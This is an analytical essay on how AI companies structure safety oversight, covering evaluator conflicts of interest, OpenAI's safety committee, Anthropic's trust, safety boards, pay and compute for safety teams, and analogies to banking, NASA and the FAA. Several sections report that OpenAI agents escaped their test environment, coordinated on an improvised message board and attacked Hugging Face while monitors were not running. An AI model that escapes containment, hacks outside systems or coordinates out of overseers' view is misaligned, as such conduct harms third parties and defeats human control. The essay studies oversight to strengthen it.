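A dual role can create a conflict even if no one moves between organizations. Marc Warner co-founded the British AI company Faculty in 2014 and runs it. UKTN's *Faculty founder named Accenture CTO after acquisition* (2026) reported that the consulting firm Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty in March 2026 and chose Warner as Accenture's chief technology officer. Accenture's *Marc Warner* page lists both titles and his seat on the firm's global management committee. Zonebourse, a financial data site, also lists both posts as active. On 18 September, Anthropic announced that Faculty would lead a new team of evaluators inside the company.

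Warner is therefore responsible for people who may conclude that an Anthropic model is unsafe. He is also a senior executive of Accenture, which "helps businesses and governments deploy AI across many industries", according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A harsh finding could embarrass Accenture if it had advised clients to use that model. An information barrier between Faculty and Accenture's consultants wouldn't solve this, because Warner is on both sides of it, much like bank executives some firms class as "above the wall".

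The EU's grid rules would make a manager in this position give up one of the jobs. The comparison is imperfect, because Accenture doesn't own Anthropic, and Accenture's interest in a mild finding comes from its other business. Warner could also help the evaluators. As a member of the management committee, he can defend their budget and tell sales staff to leave them alone, and as a founder of Faculty, he has reason to protect its reputation. But the evaluators would then depend on one executive's willingness to put the smaller job first, and would have no rule to invoke if he didn't.

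Accenture could remove much of the conflict without losing Warner's expertise by giving another Faculty manager the final say on Anthropic's assessments and barring Warner from overruling or dismissing that person. Anthropic said in September that many details of the arrangement were still undecided.

### The cost of keeping people apart

Distance makes overseers less informed. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) used public data to predict the confidential ratings of 2,593 US bank holding companies, then looked at where examiners' ratings differed to find out what the examiners added to public information. Beyhaghi (2026) reported in a presentation that the ratings were closer to the predictions when examiners worked off-site or more than 50 miles from the bank, which suggests that they had learned less beyond what was public. A safety team that never hired recent model developers could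 have the same problem. It might run standard tests competently but miss a weakness that any engineer on the project could have pointed out.

The study also found that some examiners were consistently stricter than others, and that banks took less risk after tough ratings. So a company that can choose its model's evaluator may be able to get the result it wants, even if every candidate has observed a long cooling-off period.

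Waiting periods after leaving a job would be especially hard to introduce in AI. A bank examiner who can't join one bank has thousands of others, while an evaluator who can't join Anthropic has only a handful of comparable employers. Many of those employers are in California, where the law generally voids contracts that stop people from taking a new job. A company or evaluation organization there would probably need a statute, like the one Congress passed for bank examiners, to impose an enforceable waiting period on departing staff.

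Rules about assignments are easier, because an employer can normally decide who works on what. An evaluator such as METR could keep a new hire from Anthropic off Anthropic's models for a year and let them test OpenAI's instead. The team would still gain a recent insider's knowledge of how labs train models, but could not use it when assessing Anthropic, where it would be most useful. To recover some of it, the new hire could write a briefing for colleagues, who would decide what to test and what to conclude.

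Based on the grid rules, a reasonable compromise for an AI company would be to ban secondments to the safety team but let engineers join it permanently with no waiting period. The company could reserve the long waits for the few people who approve the team's conclusions. An engineer who transferred would bring the same knowledge as one on loan but would have no manager to go back to. Some good engineers would refuse to transfer, since a year or two away from building models could set back their careers. The company might have to offer them a career in safety as attractive as the one they would be leaving.

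## Independent directors, trustees and safety committees

Long waiting periods for the people who approve a safety team's conclusions would achieve little if the chief executive could choose and dismiss them. AI companies therefore give some final decisions to directors or trustees they call independent. "Independent" usually means only that the person has no job at the company, which is a poor predictor of how they will act in a dispute.

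Who can remove an oversight body's members often matters more than who appoints them. A director appointed by the chief executive can still act freely if the chief executive can't dismiss them. Short terms weaken that protection, because declining to renew an appointment has the same effect as dismissal and needs no explanation. Whoever pays the members can also influence them, as can a financial stake in the company's success. The body needs to receive evidence without requesting it, because members can't ask about incidents they haven't heard of. It also needs the power to give orders as well as advice. Whoever can rewrite the body's rules can change all of these arrangements.

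The table compares four bodies on these points. OpenAI's SSC and Anthropic's LTBT each oversee one AI developer. Microsoft and OpenAI jointly set up the Deployment Safety Board to review new models before launch. Meta's Oversight Board rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. It has no role in AI safety, but it has been giving Meta binding orders for years.

| | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's LTBT | Deployment Safety Board | Meta's Oversight Board |
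| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints members | The OpenAI Foundation's board | The existing trustees | Microsoft and OpenAI | The Board picks new members, and the trustees who hold its money appoint them |
| Who can remove them | The Foundation's board | Fellow trustees can decline to re-elect them | Each company can replace its own staff | The same trustees, for misconduct but not for their rulings |
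| Term | No published fixed term | One year | No published fixed term | Three years, renewable twice |
| Money | The Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI | Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic | The two companies pay | Meta pays into a trust and can't take the money back |
| What it sees without asking | Leaders' briefings. The chair also gets whatever the company's directors get | Notice of decisions under Anthropic's risk policy | Launches that either company submits | Appeals from users and cases from Meta |
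| What it can order | Safeguards, up to halting a release | Nothing directly, but it elects and removes a majority of directors | Approval or refusal of a launch | Whether Meta restores or removes a post |
| Who can change the rules | The Foundation's board, after notice to California | Large supermajorities of shareholders, without the trustees' consent | The two companies | Meta, the trustees and the Board together |

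### OpenAI's committee and the attorneys general

The SSC had little independence when OpenAI (2024) announced it that May. Its nine members were five employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security, and four directors, including CEO Sam Altman. Six of the nine therefore worked for the company. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board, on which Altman also sat.

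Altman left the committee that September, and Fortune (2024) reported that its powers would grow. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other three members were also directors from outside the company. Together with the full board, they could delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with their concerns. They would have regular contact with safety staff, but company leaders would brief them on the test results, so they would rely on the people they oversaw for much of their information.

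OpenAI could still have changed all of this by itself. That became harder in October 2025, because the company needed two state attorneys general not to object to its plan for a new corporate structure. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, and OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accepted a structure in which a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a public purpose.

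In return, OpenAI made commitments that appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and, in more detail, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main ones are:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
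- The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation. A contract with the company gives it an approval right over safety and security actions.
- The SSC can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair can't be a director of the company but may attend all its board and committee meetings.
- The Foundation must warn California before it makes material changes to the SSC's authority.

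These commitments give the arrangement someone outside the company to oversee it, which DeepMind's founders didn't have for the nine-member board they proposed to Google. The memorandum can end only if OpenAI and California both agree in writing, and a San Francisco court settles any disputes. This raises K, the cost of overruling the safety function in the owner's calculation. However, OpenAI only has to give notice of a change to the committee's powers, not get permission, so if Bonta disliked a change, he would probably have to persuade a judge to stop it.

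The limits of the committee's authority are also unclear. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that contains the approval right, or explained what counts as a safety and security action. The SSC oversees how the company develops and releases models, but the only stop the memorandum explicitly mentions is halting a release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during internal testing, when there was no release to halt.

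### The overlap between OpenAI's two boards

In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers from two advocacy groups, checked OpenAI's record against the commitments. It found that every Foundation director except Kolter was also a director of the company. A director who votes at the Foundation to halt a release may therefore have to defend that vote to mostly the same people at the company's next meeting. The two newest directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also run businesses that OpenAI's website features as customers.

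OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026 the Foundation would have a second director without a seat on the company's board. In September, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC, and would observe the company's board without a vote. This satisfies Delaware's condition. California's wording is slightly different. It requires one "current" Foundation director besides Kolter to sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's. "Current" could mean someone who was already a director in 2025, although OpenAI can reasonably reply that Christiano was a current director when the deadline arrived.

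Christiano's career makes it hard to say whether he is independent in the ordinary sense. He used to work at OpenAI, was one of Anthropic's first trustees, and still advises a US government centre that tests AI models, where he has agreed to stay out of model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI. But he wrote on joining that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 15% over three years. A director who says this publicly probably doesn't think his job is to reassure customers.

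The Foundation itself has a conflict of interest. Its stake in OpenAI is worth nearly $200 billion, so a delay that lowered the company's value would also reduce the money the Foundation can give away. The rule that directors must consider only the mission formally addresses this conflict, but directors can usually find a safety argument for going ahead, such as that a careful company should stay in the lead. Outsiders can't tell whether the Foundation's wealth influenced their decision.

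Staffing is an easier problem to fix. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone works for them full-time. Under the memorandum, the company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. The board could use this right to demand ten engineers for the committee. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the Foundation was a grantmaking organisation.

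### What the committee has done with its powers

Kolter testified at the same trial, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its questions or requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions. He said he had met no pushback.

This is probably the best public evidence that an AI company's safety committee can slow a launch, but it leaves out which models were delayed and for how long. OpenAI's executives may have accepted the delays because they respect the committee, or because a week or two mattered little to them. The committee didn't have to persuade anyone to get the delays that followed requests for data. If a model can't be released before the committee's final review, the committee can delay the release just by asking a question.

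The Hugging Face attack showed the limits of that power. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since 12 May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. These were safety and security decisions, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether anyone told the SSC about the warning signs. The chair's right to the information that the company's directors receive might not have helped. If executives didn't tell the directors, he had no automatic right to be told. OpenAI could close this gap by automatically reporting to the SSC whenever an agent escapes its test environment.

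In May 2026, well before the attack came to light, a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). In November he instead sued both the company and the Foundation for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight", as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported, and that its promises about safety and security are deceptive.

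News accounts of the suit mention no claim that OpenAI broke the 2025 memorandum, possibly because the memorandum mostly requires OpenAI to have certain structures. OpenAI can keep its promise to have a committee with the right powers and chair and still run its tests badly. Not For Private Gain describes the duty to consider only the mission as a weaker point for OpenAI and marks it as potentially breached. But to prove a breach, Bonta would need evidence of what directors were thinking.

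OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would together owe about $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. But California courts often count violations by the number of people affected, which could make the total enormous. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, Bonta also wants an order requiring OpenAI to develop and test its models safely. Such an order would give a judge power over decisions that the SSC was supposed to oversee.

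### The trust that elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's trustees influence the company mainly by choosing its directors, a power they gained in stages. In December 2023, a spokesperson quoted in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* said that the trust elected one of five directors and would eventually elect three. Its early choices were Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). By July 2026, the trust's appointees held a majority of the seats, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026).

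Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing set out who will hold power after it goes public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which covered the revised November 2026 filing, reported that the trust will hold a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of directors. The seven co-founders will jointly hold another special share, with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. A majority of the seven controls those votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Any four co-founders could therefore outvote all the public shareholders combined on these matters.

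NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out that the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. If they lost confidence in him, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen to dismiss him, or replace those directors with people who would. That would take longer than a direct vote but could have the same result.

Those directors also have a looser duty than OpenAI's directors do. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, and its board must balance the interests of shareholders, the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. A director could conclude in good faith that a moderately risky launch strikes the right balance, whereas OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests at all in a safety decision. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing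 duty. Anthropic has no agreement with attorneys general like the one OpenAI has.

Shareholders can also change the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority could alter the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. The company presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. The precaution is sensible because the trustees mostly answer to one another, but it also means that enough shareholders acting together could take back the independence they had granted. Nobody could change the trust without the founders if their 50.1% counts in such a vote; otherwise, the decision would depend on employees and large investors.

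Yoshino and Lemos criticised the arrangement for its secrecy, its one-year terms and the poorly understood power of shareholders to override the trust. Their point about terms needs qualifying, because the trustees, not the company, elect their successors, and a trustee who annoys Amodei can stay as long as colleagues approve. The objection to secrecy is stronger, because Anthropic hasn't published the trust agreement, and investors who buy the shares will know more about the founders' votes than about the trustees' rights.

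The founders also keep some influence over the choice of directors. The trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, which exempts it from needing an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The two members of a separate safety and risk committee are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Both have run large organisations, but they would rely heavily on Anthropic's staff to interpret a technical finding, more than Kolter or Christiano would at OpenAI.

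### How two companies got round their own safety board

The Deployment Safety Board could approve or refuse a launch in advance, but only if people brought the launch to it. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used the model. After the story appeared, it acknowledged that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board hadn't reviewed this beforehand. The board later approved the tests.

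OpenAI's directors weren't told about the tests either. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote in 2025 that they found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Altman hadn't mentioned the tests during the meeting.

Another launch caused a dispute inside OpenAI. Mira Murati, its chief technology officer at the time, testified in 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Hagey had earlier identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Murati testified under oath, but in a case brought by an OpenAI competitor, and Altman may have misunderstood his lawyers.

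In one episode a product team left the Deployment Safety Board out of the decision, and in the other an executive said the board didn't need to be involved. Nobody overruled the board in either case. A company can make it harder to skip the board by building the approval into its software, so that engineers can't offer a new model to any user until the board has signed. Someone could still avoid this check by classifying the launch as a small test or an update to an old model, so the rule would have to cover any use by people outside the company.

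### What Meta gave its Oversight Board

Meta gave its Oversight Board more protection than any AI company has given a safety body. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and promised $150 million more in 2022. The trust pays members' salaries and runs the Board's offices, so Meta can't cut off the money if it dislikes a ruling. But Meta decides whether to add money when the trust runs low, which gives members a reason to stay on reasonable terms with the company.

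If the Board decides that Meta wrongly removed a post, Meta must restore it unless that would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's general rules, which Meta must respond to publicly but may refuse. Yoshino and Lemos, both Board members, wrote that the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part.

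Aghion and Tirole's theory would predict this division of power. Meta loses almost nothing by accepting a binding ruling on one post, while its general rules affect billions of posts and its relations with governments. In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board later complained that the company had announced the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure. An AI company could make a similar bargain by letting outsiders rule on individual complaints about a chatbot while keeping every release decision for itself.

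Yoshino and Lemos advised AI companies to set up bodies with irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, removal of members only for cause, and published reasons for decisions. They also recommended a clear list of which decisions bind the company. They work for the Board and so have an interest in recommending its design, though they admitted that the Board was "far from perfect". A safety body would also find it hard to publish all its reasons, since some would describe how to misuse an AI model, but it could still publish its conclusion and the rule it applied.

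### Two designs for a stronger safety function

Caputo argued that oversight by directors alone had proved ineffective and that the staff below them needed protection too. He wanted OpenAI's evaluators and its Safety Advisory Group to report directly to the board and to have the protections he borrowed from independent US agencies. He didn't specify fixed terms for these staff, though the Fed's long terms were part of his model. Yoshino and Lemos explicitly asked for fixed terms.

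At OpenAI, this could mean that the SSC confirmed the head of evaluations for five years and set aside the team's budget in advance. To dismiss the head, Altman would have to show the SSC a cause, such as fraud. Who judged the cause would matter a great deal, since OpenAI accused the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 of a serious breach of trust without publicly saying what it was. The Fed faced the same problem in 2025, when President Trump tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denied. Cook could take the president to court and keep her seat while the case went on, but an employee of an AI company would normally have to leave the job and then sue.

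Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* that AI labs adopt internal audit, an ordinary corporate practice. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee, rather than to the managers whose work they examine. In many large companies, that committee also approves the head auditor's appointment, pay, dismissal and yearly plan.

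Auditors of this kind might pick one recent launch and check that the evaluators had tested the version the company shipped, that nobody had edited their report, and that the promised safeguards were switched on. They wouldn't decide whether the model was dangerous. Such a check would have been useful before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had stressed the importance of monitoring its agents' reasoning, but later acknowledged that its monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", which an auditor could have found out.

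Schuett also saw the auditors as a contact point for whistleblowers and a way to give directors a more accurate picture of the risks. He accepted that an audit function might not be enough. Auditors can't stop a launch, and they are employees who may hope for a promotion elsewhere in the company. They can also end up confirming that staff followed a procedure that was too weak to catch the danger. The two designs fit together fairly well, because Caputo's would protect the people who study the models, and Schuett's auditors would tell directors whether those people had been able to do their work.

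### Would either design have changed November 2023?

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit voted to dismiss Altman. They had the legal power to do so. The nonprofit had no shareholders who could vote them out, and its directors chose their own successors. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave few details.

Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to him and any staff who followed him. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave. Many had expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors could have kept their seats, but they risked governing a company with hardly any staff. By Wednesday they had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four who had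 voted against him left the board.

The crisis is an imperfect test of a safety veto. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI's new board concluded in 2024 that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety. But the directors' complaint was largely about oversight. At the 2026 trial, former directors and executives testified about Altman's resistance to the board's supervision and his alleged dishonesty (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Altman mostly answered that he wasn't aware of the accusations.

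The protections Caputo recommended would have done little for those directors, who already had most of them. Their opponents never needed to remove these protections, because employees could resign and investors could withhold money. A protected budget for the safety team would not have replaced the billions OpenAI needed for computing power. Caputo acknowledged that the crisis showed institutions alone might not be enough.

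Internal audit might have helped more, because the directors had little usable evidence. Much of their case came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four, who testified that he had spent months collecting material on Altman. Staff who heard only that their chief executive hadn't been candid had little reason to side with the board. If a head auditor had documented, over a year, that executives had left launches out of the safety review, the directors could have shown employees a record that hadn't been compiled to justify firing Altman. Some employees would still have followed him, especially with the share sale at stake, but the board might have kept enough support to negotiate.

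A safety committee is also more likely to succeed if it uses a smaller power. Postponing a model by six weeks hurts employees and investors far less than losing a chief executive they admire, which may be why Kolter met no pushback. The attorneys general have since made it harder to rewrite the SSC's powers quickly, but neither of them could make engineers stay. If the committee tried to block a model that the company's lead depended on, the same employees and investors would have much the same reasons to resist.

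Anthropic's trustees could face an even harder fight. If their directors dismissed Amodei as chief executive, the founders would still control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and his co-founders include the company's president and several of its senior leaders. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap in 2023 that a similar crisis could happen there. The trustees could prepare by agreeing in advance what evidence they would publish. They could also agree who would run the company immediately after a dismissal, since OpenAI's directors went through two interim chief executives in three days.

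## Pay, budgets and the power to reorganise

Some of the people who demanded Altman's return in November 2023 had doubts about how he ran OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever signed the employees' letter three days after voting to dismiss him. Many employees expected to sell shares soon, and safety staff owned shares too.

An AI company could adopt every measure described so far without changing those shares. Its evaluators would still gain from a successful launch, and managers would still decide their promotions. The parent would also decide how many chips they could use and whether to keep their team the following year.

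### Shares in the company they judge

In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity. AI companies don't publish how much equity individual evaluators hold, but it can be worth far more than their salaries. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reported that OpenAI had bought back nearly $7 billion of shares at a valuation of $852 billion.

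Suppose an evaluator has $4 million in OpenAI shares and thinks that blocking the next model would lower their price by 5%. She would expect to lose $200,000 if she honestly reported a finding that blocked it. The price would also fall if the model caused a disaster that OpenAI had to pay for, so the shares give her some reason to look for that kind of danger, but no reason to look for harm to other people that OpenAI wouldn't have to pay for. Apollo Research's rule against such financial interests would disqualify every OpenAI evaluator who holds the company's shares.

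Until a company lists on a stock exchange, employees can usually sell their shares only when it arranges a sale, so it controls when they get their money. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI had gone further by making departing employees sign an agreement with a clause that let it take back shares they had already earned if they criticised it publicly, or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Anyone who refused to sign would also lose the shares. Altman said that he hadn't known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. But even an unenforced threat can keep people quiet, and some of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their shares.

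A stock market listing would weaken this control, because employees could sell to anyone after an initial waiting period. An evaluator who sold all their shares would have no stake left, though the company would probably keep granting new shares each year.

Some employees plan to give their shares away. Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged 80% of their wealth, and that its staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Donors have less to gain personally from a launch, but they still have a conflict of interest, like the OpenAI Foundation's on a smaller scale, because they want the shares they give to charity to be worth a lot.

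A company could remove an evaluator's financial stake by buying her shares at a fixed price when she joined the safety team and paying her in cash from then on. She would give up gains that have made her colleagues rich, so the salary would have to be high, and some good candidates would refuse anyway. European banking rules address bonuses by requiring banks to pay risk and compliance staff for meeting the goals of their own function, regardless of how well the business they check is doing. However, those staff may still own shares in the bank.

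### What happened when banks changed how they paid analysts

In 2003, US regulators required Wall Street banks to strictly separate research analysts' pay from investment banking. The banks employed analysts to tell investors which shares to buy, while competing for fees from the companies that issued those shares. In *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda recounted allegations that investment bankers pushed analysts during the dot-com boom to write favourable reports that would attract business.

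Ten firms settled for $1.4 billion without admitting or denying the charges. According to Estadão's *Multa encerra processo contra corretoras nos EUA*, they paid $487.5 million in penalties, gave up $387.5 million in gains, and spent $432.5 million on five years of independent research for investors. The settlement eventually covered twelve banks and two individuals. It barred bankers from any say in analysts' pay and barred banks from basing that pay on investment banking revenue. It also ended bankers' influence over research budgets and required a chaperone from the legal or compliance department for many of their conversations with analysts.

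Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017) examined whether analysts gave better recommendations to companies that did business with their own bank. This bias fell substantially at the banks that had settled but remained strong at banks outside the settlement. Industry rules from 2002 already stopped those other banks from paying analysts for particular deals, so banning the most direct reward doesn't seem to have been enough. But the settling banks had also paid large fines and suffered a public scandal, so the settlement's pay rules may explain only part of the drop.

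Another study, by Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), found that analysts had stopped giving extra optimistic ratings to their banks' clients but were still reluctant to give them pessimistic ones. This is discouraging for AI companies because a safety team's most important task is to deliver bad news. The banks' business interests also kept some influence over analysts' pay. In a survey of 365 analysts, Brown, Call and colleagues (2015) found that 44% considered success in generating underwriting business or trading commissions very important to their pay. The rules prohibited rewarding analysts for underwriting business but not for trading commissions, and the survey question covered both, so the answer doesn't prove that banks broke the rules.

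The banks have since won release from much of this. They argued in court motions that later industry rules had made the special restrictions unnecessary, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC agrees to ease long-standing research analyst restrictions on major banks* (2025). The SEC agreed to changes in December 2025, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement*. Uyeda called the requirements "outdated and costly". The court has now approved the changes, according to FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. FINRA's own 2015 rule still keeps bankers out of decisions on analysts' pay and research budgets.

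The settlement's terms lasted for two decades partly because the banks couldn't change them alone. In 2010 a judge refused to let bankers and analysts talk without a chaperone, even though the SEC had agreed to the change. If an AI company separated its evaluators' pay from its launches only through internal policy, it could reverse that policy at the next pay review.

### Safety staff who depend on the programme they check

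The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had hit the wing during launch 16 days earlier. Engineers had asked for images of the damage, but managers didn't obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. The safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding and couldn't carry out their own detailed analyses. The board concluded that pressure over costs and schedules could easily influence their judgement without anyone intending it. Safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam strike, but they accepted the analysis when they should have questioned it.

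The board recommended an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or programme costs. NASA later gave some engineers a role of this kind. They work closely with a project, but the project doesn't fund them, and they can take a disagreement up a separate chain of command.

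That solution relied on headquarters having wider interests than the shuttle programme did. Senior executives at an AI company usually want a launch as much as the product team does, so moving control of the safety budget from a product manager to the chief executive would change little. If the board set the budget a year or more in advance, it would be harder for executives to threaten the safety team with cuts.

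The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to certify on its behalf that aircraft designs meet safety rules, but Boeing still pays them. Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, while it was seeking approval for the 737 MAX, and a committee of the House of Representatives later obtained the results. Of those surveyed, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The results show that many of these employees didn't feel free to use the authority the FAA had given them. Two MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, but the survey can't show that pressure on these employees caused them.

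Congress responded in 2020 with a law that forbids managers to interfere with such employees, who act with a regulator's authority, and Boeing changed how it managed them. In February 2024 an expert panel created under that law reported that Boeing's new structure reduced the opportunities for interference but still allowed retaliation, particularly through salaries and the rankings that determine who is furloughed first. An AI company that took this finding seriously would let someone outside the management chain set evaluators' salaries and decide which of them to lay off.

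The FAA had meanwhile taken back another task it had delegated to Boeing, the final check of each new 737 MAX and, later, each new 787. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of these checks, with Boeing and FAA inspectors working in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA check whether Boeing's inspectors find fewer faults than its own. The arrangement resembles the random rechecks that Kofman and Lawarree recommended for auditors.

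### The promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Safety researchers need chips as well as salaries. They have to run large models many times to study how the models fail, and the chips they use can't train the next product or serve customers at the same time. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how to control AI much more intelligent than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike would lead it, and the company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort.

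About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to that. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. When it asked for extra chips between reviews, executives routinely refused. Leike partly confirmed this when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Five of his sources said the problem worsened after the attempt to fire Altman, but one said it had existed from the start.

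The wording of the pledge made it hard to tell whether OpenAI was keeping it. One source said nobody had told the team whether it would get 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. The pledge also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company spread the promised amount evenly over four years while its total computing power doubled every year, it would keep the pledge even though the team's share would fall from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth.

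A more useful pledge would specify the chip-hours per quarter and name someone outside management who receives the usage records. This would raise q, the chance of discovery in the owner's calculation. OpenAI could still have redirected the chips, but it couldn't have relied on the promise's ambiguity. Some of Kahn's sources thought that only Sutskever had enough influence to win chips for the team, so its budget depended on his standing with the people he later tried to remove. He did no work at OpenAI after the failed dismissal.

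Research with no immediate product can lose resources even when it has nothing to do with safety. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026) reported, citing ten current and former employees, that the company had moved resources from experimental work to the models behind its chatbot. Executives can cut safety research without disliking it if they rank it below work that brings in money sooner.

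A safety team's resources also include time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about this, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated risk framework. In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles had "come down greatly", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). If the number of models doubles while the number of evaluators stays the same, each model gets half as much attention, even if nobody cuts the safety budget.

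### Four teams at OpenAI

A parent company can avoid refusing a safety team's requests by dissolving the team. OpenAI has closed or reorganised several groups that worked on the dangers of AI.

| Team | Created | Ended | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | OpenAI moved the staff into other research teams after both leaders left |
| AGI Readiness | No public launch date | October 2024 | OpenAI dissolved it when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
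| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | February 2026 | OpenAI reassigned the staff and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist" |
| Preparedness | October 2023 | July 2026, according to the Financial Times | OpenAI says that the team still exists |

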